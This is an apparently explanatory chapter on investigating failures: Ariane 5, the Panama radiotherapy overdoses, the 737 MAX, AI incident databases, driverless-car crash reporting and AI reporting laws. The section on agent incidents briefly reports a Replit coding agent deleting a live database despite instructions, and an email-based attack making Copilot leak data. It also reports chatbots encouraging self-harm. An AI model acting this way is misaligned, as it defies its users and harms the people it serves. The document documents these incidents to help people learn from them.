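Incident reports can show that a machine is hurting people, but investigators still have to find out why. They usually begin with a timeline. They then ask "why" repeatedly, draw the combinations of causes as a fault tree, and rank the possible corrective actions by strength. The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket is useful for comparing these methods because the evidence about its technical causes is unusually complete.

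### A timeline of the Ariane 5 failure

On 4 June 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket, which was uncrewed, veered off course and exploded less than a minute into its first flight. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) presents the findings of the nine-member Inquiry Board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions.

The rocket had two inertial reference units, which sensed its movements and calculated its speed and the direction it was pointing. One unit was active and the other ran alongside it as a backup, with identical hardware and software. The main computer used their data to steer by swivelling the engine nozzles.

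| Seconds after the start of ignition | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The reference units enter flight mode; a function that aligns them is set to run for another 50 seconds |
| About 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The backup unit's computer stops |
| About 0.05 seconds later | The active unit stops for the same reason and sends diagnostic data, which the main computer reads as flight data |
| Moments later | The nozzles swing to their limits to correct a deviation that has not happened |
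| 39 | The rocket meets the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees; its boosters tear away and it destroys itself |

A timeline can rule out explanations for an accident, even though it doesn't provide one. Two working units are very unlikely to break down by chance within a twentieth of a second of each other, so the Board had reason to look for something they shared. The Board also found that fluctuations in the hydraulic pressure that moved the main engine's nozzle had no bearing on the loss, although they were significant and, having begun at 22 seconds, might have looked like the start of the trouble.

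The rocket could transmit failure details only from whichever unit failed first. Searchers recovered both units from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad, and investigators read the remaining details from the units' memories. They then reproduced the failure by running the software with the flight's actual trajectory, whereas AECL's engineers never managed to reproduce the Therac-25 overdose in Hamilton.

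### Asking "why" repeatedly

Toyota popularised the habit of asking "why" about five times, until the answers lead from the damage to something an organisation can change. For Ariane 5, the answers might run like this:

1. Why did the rocket break up? Its nozzles swung as far as they could go and turned it too sharply.
2. Why did the nozzles swing? The main computer was steering by diagnostic data.
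3. Why was it receiving diagnostic data? A software error had made the active reference unit shut down.
4. Why did the error occur? The program tried to fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit format that cannot hold anything above 32,767, and the number was too large.
5. Why was it too large? The number depended on horizontal speed, which built up five times faster than on Ariane 4, the rocket the software came from.

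The obvious remedy is to protect the conversion so that an oversized number cannot stop the program. But these answers come from only one line of questioning. After the fourth answer, an investigator could just as well have asked why nobody had already protected the conversion.

Engineers had looked for conversions that could fail in this way. They found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed that those variables had either physical limits or a large safety margin. They were wrong about the one that depended on horizontal speed. Nobody had noted the reasoning in the source code, so an outside reviewer was unlikely to question it.

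Another path starts with the function that made the conversion. It aligned the units on the launch pad and had no use after liftoff. On earlier Ariane rockets, engineers had let it keep running after liftoff so that they could restart the countdown after a last-minute hold without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the new rocket would share software with the earlier rockets. The function was due to switch off about ten seconds after it caused the failure.

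All these answers are true, and repeatedly asking why provides no rule for choosing between them or deciding when to stop. This matters when the investigator has a stake in the result. A supplier could stop at the new rocket's trajectory, which it had not chosen, while the project's managers could stop at the supplier's unprotected conversion.

### Drawing a fault tree

A fault tree keeps the paths together. AECL drew one before the Therac-25 hurt anyone, but investigators can also draw one after an accident. They mark whether each event needs all the causes beneath it (an AND gate) or just one of them (an OR gate). A simplified tree for Ariane 5 looks like this:

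- **Guidance is lost** if both of these happen:
  - The active unit stops.
  - The backup unit stops.
- **Either unit stops** if one of these happens:
  - Its hardware breaks down.
  - A software error shuts it down.
- **The software error shuts a unit down** if all of these are true:
  - The alignment function is running in flight.
  - The rocket's horizontal speed produces a number that is too large.
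  - The conversion is unprotected.
  - The computer shuts down after any error.

Changing any one of the last four conditions would have saved the rocket, so singling out one of them as the root cause would be arbitrary.

The tree also shows why the backup didn't help. Suppose, using invented rates, that each unit's hardware fails in 1 flight in 1,000. If these failures are independent, both units fail in 1 flight in a million. Suppose the software error also occurs in 1 flight in 1,000. Both units run the same program and measure the same movements, so the error stops both, and the rocket loses guidance in about 1 flight in 1,000. An analyst who treated the software errors in the two units as independent would calculate that each unit fails in about 2 flights in 1,000 and both fail in about 4 in a million, which is 250 times too low. On Ariane 5's real trajectory, the error was practically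 certain.

The people who specified the units were thinking of random hardware failures, for which shutting down a broken unit and switching to a spare makes sense. The Lions report traces this focus to a culture in the Ariane programme of treating software as correct until shown to be faulty. The Board recommended the opposite assumption, which IEC 62304 later adopted for medical devices.

A fault tree contains only the causes that somebody thinks of. AECL's tree left out programming errors. An investigator knows what happened, but could still draw the whole Ariane 5 tree without asking why no test had revealed the error.

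### Ranking the corrective actions

Many hospitals rank corrective actions on a scale developed by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals. The scale follows the same principle as the ranking of controls in a hazard log but has three levels: stronger (such as changes to equipment), intermediate (such as checklists) and weaker (such as training, warnings and new policies).

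The Board made 14 recommendations. Here is one way to place four of them on the scale:

| Recommendation | Strength | What it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the alignment function after lift-off | Stronger | This failure |
| Make sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error | Stronger | Many failures, including some from unknown errors |
| Run complete simulations with real equipment before each mission | Intermediate | Errors that appear on the planned trajectory |
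| Include outside experts in reviews | Weaker | Whatever the experts notice |

The scale measures how reliably an action works, but not how many faults it covers. Switching off the alignment function is almost certain to work, but it removes only a known fault. A full simulation takes more effort and can miss faults, but it could have caught this one before anyone had thought of it.

The project had planned to include the real reference units in its simulations. In 1992 it decided to use software models of them instead, partly because the units had supposedly passed all the necessary tests on their own and artificial signals would have made the simulation less precise. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought a less precise simulation with the real units would have been better and could have exposed the failure.

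### Leveson's alternative

Leveson thinks that investigators should stop looking for a root cause. Her method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), treats safety as a problem of control. It asks why the people, organisations and machines that were supposed to keep a system within safe limits didn't do so. She describes five steps in her *CAST Handbook* (2019), and for Ariane 5 they might go as follows:

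1. **Define the hazard and the limit that should have contained it.** The hazard is a rocket steering by false data. The limit is that the main computer must never act on data that do not describe the flight.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This shows who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back, from the space agencies through the contractors to the computers on board.
3. **Examine each part of the structure.** The investigator asks what each person or component was responsible for, and why their actions seemed sensible at the time.
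4. **Examine the structure as a whole.** This covers communication, safety culture, commercial pressure and changes over time.
5. **Plan the improvements.** Somebody becomes responsible for each change and later checks whether it worked.

The third step produces most of the explanation:

| Part | What went wrong | Why it seemed sensible |
|---|---|---|
| Reference unit | It shut down after a software error | Its designers expected only hardware to fail, and there was a backup |
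| Supplier | It built a unit that could not cope with Ariane 5's flight | It followed a specification that left out the trajectory |
| Project partners | They left the real units out of the simulations | The units had passed their own tests and similar ones flew on Ariane 4 |
| Reviewers | They missed the unsafe assumption | The source code did not explain it |

The Board found all of this without CAST, so the method's advantage here is mainly that it makes such questions routine. But a CAST investigator would also have had to ask the project partners why they jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the reference units. That decision helps to explain both the faulty safety margin and the missing test. The Board considered it especially important but did not explain why the partners made it.

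ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) calls the Board independent. Its members came from outside the project teams, but the heads of the European and French space agencies appointed them, and some worked for aerospace companies. The findings don't show whether these ties affected how hard the Board pressed the partners.

CAST takes more work than a list of five questions, and it can spread responsibility so widely that nobody feels obliged to act. Leveson replies that an accurate chain of events may still not be the most useful explanation for preventing the next accident. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us about accident* (2019) lists CAST among four systems methods that safety researchers have used widely since 2000, though wide use doesn't show that these methods prevent more accidents.

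### The shielding blocks in Panama City

In May 2001 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent a team of doctors and physicists to Panama's National Oncology Institute, where cancer patients had received about twice the intended dose of radiation. The hospital placed blocks in the radiation beam to shield healthy tissue, and it used software to work out how long each treatment should last. The IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) describes how a workaround led to the overdoses:

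1. An oncologist wanted a map of the dose for a beam with five blocks, but for such maps the software accepted only four.
2. At first the physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation, which made the dose a few per cent too low.
3. In August 2000 they found that they could enter several blocks as one shape by tracing all the inner edges in a loop and then all the outer edges in another.
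4. If they traced both loops in the same direction, the software roughly doubled the treatment time. If they traced them in opposite directions, the time was correct.

The software gave no warning, and the diagram on the screen looked correct either way. The manual stated that it made no difference whether an outline ran clockwise or anticlockwise. The IAEA's team got the same error when it traced a single small block with a double loop, so the number of blocks was not the cause.

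The hospital treated 28 patients using the wrong treatment times. Eight had died by the time the team arrived, at least five of them probably from radiation. The team expected about three-quarters of the 20 survivors to develop serious complications.

An investigator asking "why" could quickly arrive at careless physicists or bad software, depending on the first few answers. A fault tree makes it harder to stop there. Patients received an overdose only because the software calculated the wrong time AND nobody caught the mistake, and people had several opportunities to catch it:

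- Two physicists checked and signed each patient's chart, but they checked only that they had copied the computer's numbers correctly. Nobody calculated a treatment time by hand.
- In November 2000 oncologists noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea and asked the physicists to review their treatment plans. The physicists reviewed the charts and found nothing wrong.
- Outside auditors tested the software in February 2001, while the overdoses were still going on. They used an ordinary single block, and the dose was within 2.1% of the correct one. Nobody had told them about the new method.
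- The affected patients' treatments lasted about twice as long as similar patients' treatments. The staff treated 70 to 80 people a day, however, often with only a technologist present in the evening.

CAST helps explain why so many checks failed. In both their routine checks and their November review, the physicists assumed that the computer's answer was right, so the review could not catch what the routine checks had missed. The two kinds of check had the same weakness as Ariane 5's identical units. The physicists also saw a correct diagram every time they used the new method, which gave them a reason to trust it. They identified the problem in March 2001.

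A CAST investigator would also look beyond the hospital. The manufacturer told users in its manual to verify every result independently, but didn't clearly explain how to enter the blocks. The regulator had been asking for the hospital's quality assurance procedures since 1997 and had begun disciplinary action in October 2000, yet the hospital was still treating patients in a department the regulator had never authorised.

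Telling physicists to trace one block at a time would be a weaker action, and it would prevent only this mistake. Software that rejected a double loop would be a stronger action, but it too would prevent only this mistake. The IAEA recommended checking every treatment time by hand and, where hospitals could manage it, placing radiation detectors on patients. A detector would reveal an overdose from any cause.

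The warning spread faster abroad than it had within Panama. The hospital's director learned of the overdoses in mid-March, and the health ministry was seeking help by 24 March, but the hospital did not inform the radiation regulator until 14 May. The IAEA alerted governments on 22 May, before its team had started work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then warned American users in *Information Notice 2001-08* (2001) without waiting for the full details. Those users could check their own software, unlike the hospitals that AECL had assured there were no other cases.

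### The 737 MAX before the first crash

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to improve how the plane handled with its nose at a steep angle to the oncoming air. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a wing-like surface on the tail. In the original design, it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

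The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and they blame both Boeing and the FAA. The main events were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and finds the result "catastrophic" |
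| June 2013 | Boeing employees plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training |
| December 2015 | A Boeing engineer asks whether a single faulty sensor could make MCAS misfire |
| 30 March 2016, 8:00 | Managers approve the redesign that lets MCAS activate at lower speeds |
| 30 March 2016, 11:16 | Boeing's chief technical pilot asks the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual; the FAA official, unaware of the redesign, agrees |
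| March 2017 | The FAA certifies the plane |
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air Flight 610 crashes in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashes, killing all 157 people on board |

In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS did this more than 20 times while the pilots tried to bring the nose back up.

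Boeing's hazard assessment did not keep up with the design. In December 2018 the company told the FAA that its table of hazards still described an MCAS failure using the preliminary limits. Its engineers had analysed single and multiple failures before the redesign and decided they did not need to repeat the analysis. They had also judged repeated activations to be no worse than one. But two activations at the new limit, if the pilots did not reverse them, would move the stabiliser by 5 degrees, more than eight times the original limit of 0.6 degrees. Boeing concluded that none of this had violated its own process or the FAA's rules.

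A fault tree shows how much the design relied on the pilots. One bad sensor was enough to set off MCAS, so the only remaining AND gate joined that event to the pilots failing to respond in time. After the first crash, a Boeing official defended this design to the American Airlines pilots' union by saying that the function and a trained pilot worked together as one system. But Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed, and it has found no record of telling the FAA about the 2012 simulator result. The two branches of the tree were also not independent, because the false sensor reading that triggered MCAS set off several cockpit alarms as well, which made it harder for the crew to respond.

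CAST focuses on what each organisation knew. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. An international panel of aviation authorities later concluded that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through separate groups, and would probably have examined it more closely if its technical staff had understood the whole design. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training, which gave it a commercial reason to make MCAS look minor. The committee could not determine whether the technical pilot himself knew about the redesign when he wrote to the FAA three hours later.

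### The 737 MAX after the first crash

Investigators quickly identified MCAS as a major factor in the Lion Air crash. The FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for a stabiliser that moves on its own, and let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing changed the software. A reminder counts as a weaker action on the scale that hospitals use to rank corrective actions.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a repair, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, assuming that 99% of crews would respond correctly. Two crews had already faced the fault on the same plane. The first recovered after nearly crashing, but the second crashed the next day. If the FAA's assumption were right, the chance of losing at least one of those two flights would have been only about 2%. Two flights are a small sample, but they were a good reason to doubt the 99%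 figure.

Indonesian investigators also found that the written report from the crew that recovered did not mention a continuous stall warning or their use of the emergency procedure. Neither the mechanics nor the next crew had that information.

Congressional staff later asked Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, whether he had seen serious red flags in what the agency learned after the Lion Air crash, including the single sensor and the lack of a risk assessment for the redesign. He said he had not, because the design relied on pilots to intervene. At a meeting in late November 2018, Boeing had told the pilots' union that a software fix might take about six weeks. The Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed fifteen weeks after that meeting. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the crash, when every other civil aviation authority had already done so.

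The FAA therefore had a working explanation and an estimate of the danger before the second crash. Better analysis might have produced a higher estimate, but someone with the authority to ground the plane would still have had to act on it.

### Whether root-cause analysis works

Hospitals carry out enough root-cause analyses for researchers to see what usually comes of them. *Our Current Approach to Root Cause Analysis* (Kellogg et al., 2017) reviewed 302 analyses from eight years at an American academic hospital. Only 106 of them proposed solutions. The most common proposals were training, process changes and reinforcement of existing policies, which together made up more than half the total. Several types of event kept happening despite repeated analyses.

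This is good evidence that the hospital chose many weak actions, but weaker evidence that the analyses achieved nothing, because the researchers had no comparable hospital that didn't do them. In a large hospital, some types of event would also probably recur even if they were becoming rarer.

Peerally and colleagues (2017), in *The Problem with Root Cause Analysis*, offer an explanation but no measurements. They argue that the method's name encourages people to look for a single cause, that managers and staff can steer an investigation to protect themselves, and that hospitals analyse events one at a time without learning from one another. The Canadian cancer clinic had this last problem before its fluorouracil overdose.

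Other industries have similar problems. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) cites regulators' concerns that organisations are not learning well enough from incidents, and calls for analyses that uncover underlying causes. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015) argues that a failure to learn often reflects a deeper problem in an organisation's culture. If so, a new investigation method will not help much by itself.

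In 2022 NHS England published the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework to replace rules that required hospitals to investigate every event that met the definition of a serious incident, usually with a root-cause analysis. Hospitals must still investigate certain deaths and other specified events, but otherwise they can concentrate on the incidents they expect to learn most from. They are also supposed to examine the whole system of care instead of searching for a root cause.

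This should leave more time for investigating thoroughly and acting on the findings. It also gives hospitals more say over which of their own failures to examine, so a hospital could avoid an embarrassing subject by deciding it had little left to learn about it. NHS England based the change on dissatisfaction with the old system, not on a trial showing that the new one prevents more harm.

Defenders of root-cause analysis agree that many hospitals do it badly, but don't think they should abandon it. In 2015 the National Patient Safety Foundation, an American non-profit, published *RCA²*, with the second "A" standing for "actions". It advised hospitals to start an analysis within 72 hours, to include at least one stronger or intermediate action (more training alone would not qualify), and to measure whether each action worked.

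Defenders of root-cause analysis can also cite the Department of Veterans Affairs, which used analyses of suicides on psychiatric wards across many hospitals to write a checklist of dangerous fittings to find and remove. *Examination of the Effectiveness of the Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist* (Watts et al., 2012) found that the suicide rate on those wards fell by about two-thirds after hospitals began using the checklist. Suicides there were already rare, and the researchers compared only the periods before and after, so other changes may have contributed. But the department had pooled its analyses and made physical changes to the wards, which the hospital in Kellogg's study seldom did.

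## The first incident records for AI: public databases and driverless cars

The AI Incident Database began in late 2018 as one engineer's attempt to give AI developers a shared record of past failures, like the one aviation already had. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls that companies were repeating the same mistakes because nobody had built such a record. The AIAAIC Repository, a similar collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation, started in 2019, and the OECD launched its own monitor in 2023.

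Reporting to these databases is voluntary, so they depend mainly on news coverage. But since 2021, the US road-safety regulator has required makers of driverless cars to report crashes.

### How a news story becomes a record

Suppose a newspaper reports that a shop's chatbot told a customer to mix two cleaning products that together give off a toxic gas. A reader can send the article to the AI Incident Database, where editors check that it describes harm or near harm and that an AI system may have played a part. They open a new record or, if the database already covers the event, add the article to the existing record. AIAAIC's editors also work by hand. The OECD's monitor scans news outlets, groups articles about the same event and generates labels for the type of harm, its severity, the people affected and the place.

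The editors can learn from the article what the chatbot said and who got hurt. An investigator would need the full conversation, the instructions the shop had given the chatbot and a list of recent changes to it to find out why it happened. Sidhu and colleagues want companies to preserve such evidence, but journalists rarely get to see it. The Ariane 5 investigators, by contrast, could read the memories of the computers that had failed.

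Under one classification scheme for the database, people record the technical cause of each failure and can mark it as "known" or "potential". A potential cause is usually an informed guess by someone outside the company. Nobody has applied this or any other scheme to the whole database.

News coverage also makes dramatic events reported in English more likely to become records than slow or widely spread harms. For example, a brain-scan program that gradually missed more bleeds would probably never make the news.

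### Separating exposure from harm

As with aviation reports, a rising number of AI incident records may reflect wider use or more attention rather than greater danger. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating harm separately from exposure, the opportunity for harm.

An analyst first defines exactly what to count, among whom and over what period, then estimates total harm and total exposure for two successive periods. If harms doubled from 100 to 200 while use tripled, harm per use fell by a third. The two trends together put the problem in one of four categories:

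| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If experts can't narrow an estimate to within a factor of 100, the analyst should leave the problem unclassified.

The researchers tried this on conversations in which American users sought support over suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching records in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2024 records described one person each, but the 2025 records covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms. Nine of the twelve covered individual cases or safety tests, so most of the total probably came from the other three, which described wider problems. One of those three drew on an OpenAI statement about its users, so a single company statement can change the count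 by thousands.

Comparing two periods cancels out reporting bias only if the bias is the same in both. That is doubtful here, because several deaths and lawsuits drew a lot of attention to chatbots and suicide during those years.

### A registry for AI agents

General databases rarely record the details that matter most for AI agents, which are programs that use tools such as email or a code editor to carry out tasks. An investigator would want to know what the agent had access to and what set it off. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidate records and merged duplicates, leaving 487. Each record includes a source and a supporting quotation, and marks unknown details as unknown.

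The registry distinguishes harm that happened from harm that someone had only shown to be possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything, which counts as real harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. This counts only as a demonstration because there was no evidence that it had hurt a customer.

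| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Real harm occurred in 38% of the recorded cases, but that percentage is a poor measure of how dangerous agents are. It would have been lower if researchers had disclosed twice as many vulnerabilities, even though the agents would have been no safer.

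The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, includes only failures that an attacker triggers. A developer that relied only on it would not test for failures like the Replit deletion.

### Why the databases still rely on the news

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would also collect and share records of incidents, but eight years later they have not done so in the way he wanted. He thinks companies worry that people suing them could obtain a detailed record of harm. He also thinks governments find it politically difficult to collect data that could expose powerful companies to lawsuits, although they have coordinated data on security flaws for decades.

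He therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents. He suggests that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability.

This may be realistic, but it would leave much of the knowledge inside each company. One developer could fix its chatbot while its competitors repeated the mistake, which is the problem the database was meant to solve. Starting with security would also postpone work on harms that involve no attacker, such as those in most of the chatbot conversations about suicide.

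### The Standing General Order

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a Standing General Order requiring named companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Until then, it had no consistent source of prompt information about these crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, as in Waymo's robotaxis. It also covers "Level 2" systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control the speed while a human driver remains responsible.

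NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) is the current version. It applies to crashes on public roads if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
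| Damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

The deadline is counted from when the company hears of the crash, even if only from an unverified complaint or a news story. A late, incomplete or false report can bring a penalty of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

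Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes until the amendment to NHTSA's reporting order took effect in June 2025. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of minor damage when another vehicle hits a driverless car, reports of crashes whose only serious result was that a Level 2 car was towed, and updates with no new information. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version left out useful reports and did little about underreporting.

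The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to replace it with a permanent regulation. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA refused requests to collect data on near misses or mileage, or to have companies' reports independently checked. It argued that reporting near misses would add to companies' work, and that verification would delay reports, which it wants while the evidence is fresh.

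A crash-based system can miss a serious hazard. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. Waymo reported no collisions, so the order didn't require reports of these events. Waymo recalled its software and said the fix was fully in place by 17 November 2025. But The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says most of the reported incidents happened after that date. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked.

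### Comparing one company with another

NHTSA uses the reports to choose which crashes to investigate, but its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns against using them to rank companies. A driverless car usually records a crash in detail and can alert its operator, but the manufacturer of a privately owned Level 2 car may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. A manufacturer whose cars send data automatically will therefore learn of more crashes and may look more dangerous than one whose cars don't. Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel.

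People have compared robotaxi crash rates with those of human drivers anyway. Tesla reported nine robotaxi crashes in Austin between July and November 2025. 24tv.ua's *Статистика аварий Tesla Robotaxi оказалась хуже, чем у обычных водителей*, relaying an analysis by the news site Electrek, puts the fleet's mileage at about 500,000. That is about one crash every 55,000 miles, compared with one every 200,000 for human drivers, counting crashes not reported to police.

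At the human rate, Tesla would have had 2.5 crashes on average, and nine or more would happen by chance only about once in 900 such periods. The comparison is partly unfair to Tesla, because Tesla must report even a robotaxi that damages a fence at walking pace, which a human driver might not report to anyone. But the cars also had human monitors on board to prevent crashes, which biases the comparison in Tesla's favor. The numbers give NHTSA good reason to look more closely, but they aren't enough to determine how Tesla compares with human drivers, let alone with Waymo.

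### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too. According to Cruise, the car's software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her. She survived with serious injuries.

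Cruise's early public statements described the other driver's role and how its own car had braked, but not the dragging. The next day, employees who knew about the dragging met regulators and tried to show them a 45-second video that included it. The regulators saw only part of the video because of internet problems, according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). The employees didn't tell them what the rest showed. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order.

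The omission became public on 24 October, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department said Cruise had shown it only footage up to the car's first stop, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained it had shown the department the full video.

Cruise and General Motors commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reviewed 200,000 documents, interviewed 88 employees and blamed "a failure of leadership" (SFist, *Cruise Offers Mea Culpa In Form of Third-Party Report*, 2024). It found that executives had treated regulators as adversaries (Welch, *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, 2024), but it found no intentional deception (SiliconANGLE, *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident*, 2024). The engineering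 firm Exponent examined the car's behaviour and concluded that the car could not have predicted the first collision.

The financial penalties came later in 2024:

- In June, the California Public Utilities Commission approved a settlement of $112,500.
- In September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports.
- In November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

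The inquiry was harsher than one might expect from a law firm that Cruise was paying. However, its finding about intent, which probably mattered most to the company's legal position, is hard to reconcile with what Cruise admitted ten months later.

NHTSA's penalty was about 1% of the legal maximum. Losing the permits did more damage. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

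### Crash narratives that the public cannot read

NHTSA's form includes a free-text narrative in which the company describes what the car did after the impact. Cruise should have mentioned the dragging there. But a company can ask NHTSA to withhold three fields from the public as confidential business information: the narrative, the version of the driving system, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. NHTSA still receives the full text, and the company is supposed to mark only the specific words that need protection.

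Waymo and other operators have published detailed crash narratives, while Tesla withheld all of its robotaxi narratives until 2026. When the Washington Post sued NHTSA in 2025 to obtain withheld crash data, Tesla argued that competitors could use such data to judge how well each version of its hardware and software worked. That concern is plausible for version numbers, but less so for a full description of a car hitting a fence. Tesla's critics reply that outsiders can't tell whether the company is learning from its crashes without knowing what happened in them.

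In May 2026 some of those descriptions became public. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin in which a remote human operator was driving. One operator drove a car over a kerb into a metal fence, and the other hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles an hour. Without the descriptions, a reader would probably have blamed the software. They also seem to reveal little that a competitor could use.

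State transport departments and Consumer Reports (2026) were among those who raised concerns with NHTSA about public access to the data. NHTSA replied that federal law bars it from sharing confidential material even with state governments, but that it will keep reviewing whether it can release more. Companies' redactions also cover fatal crashes. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found that redacted federal records included three more fatal crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot or its more advanced Full Self-Driving system was reportedly on.

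## Reporting duties in AI laws, 2024 to 2026

US companies must report driverless-car crashes to a federal regulator, but no federal law generally requires them to report dangerous behaviour by a chatbot or an AI agent. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes other laws that may apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people about certain leaks of personal data. But a developer that discovers alarming behaviour during testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked and no investor or customer was harmed.

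California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that fill part of this gap. The EU and China have reporting duties of their own. This is how they compare in December 2026:

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | China, generative AI services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider | Provider | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Provider |
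| To whom | National authority | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Relevant regulators |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, or reasonable belief in one | Critical safety incident | Illegal content |
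| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | No fixed number of days |
| Near misses | No | Not in general | Only some cases of deception | Only some cases of deception | Only some cases of deception | Harm not required |
| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Specified information exempt | Officials must protect trade secrets |
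| Maximum penalty | Set by each country | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Depends on other laws |
| In force | Not in practice | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 | Yes |

### The European Union and China

Article 73 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help run a water supply, screen job applicants or control a regulated product. The provider must report a "serious incident". As Sidhu and colleagues explain, this means an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

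- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the AI Act gives the provider 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report most other cases. European makers of medical devices have the same deadlines. The Act also borrows two duties from the device rules. The provider must investigate the incident, and until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could spoil evidence about the cause. If the AI is itself a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because the device rules already cover injuries.

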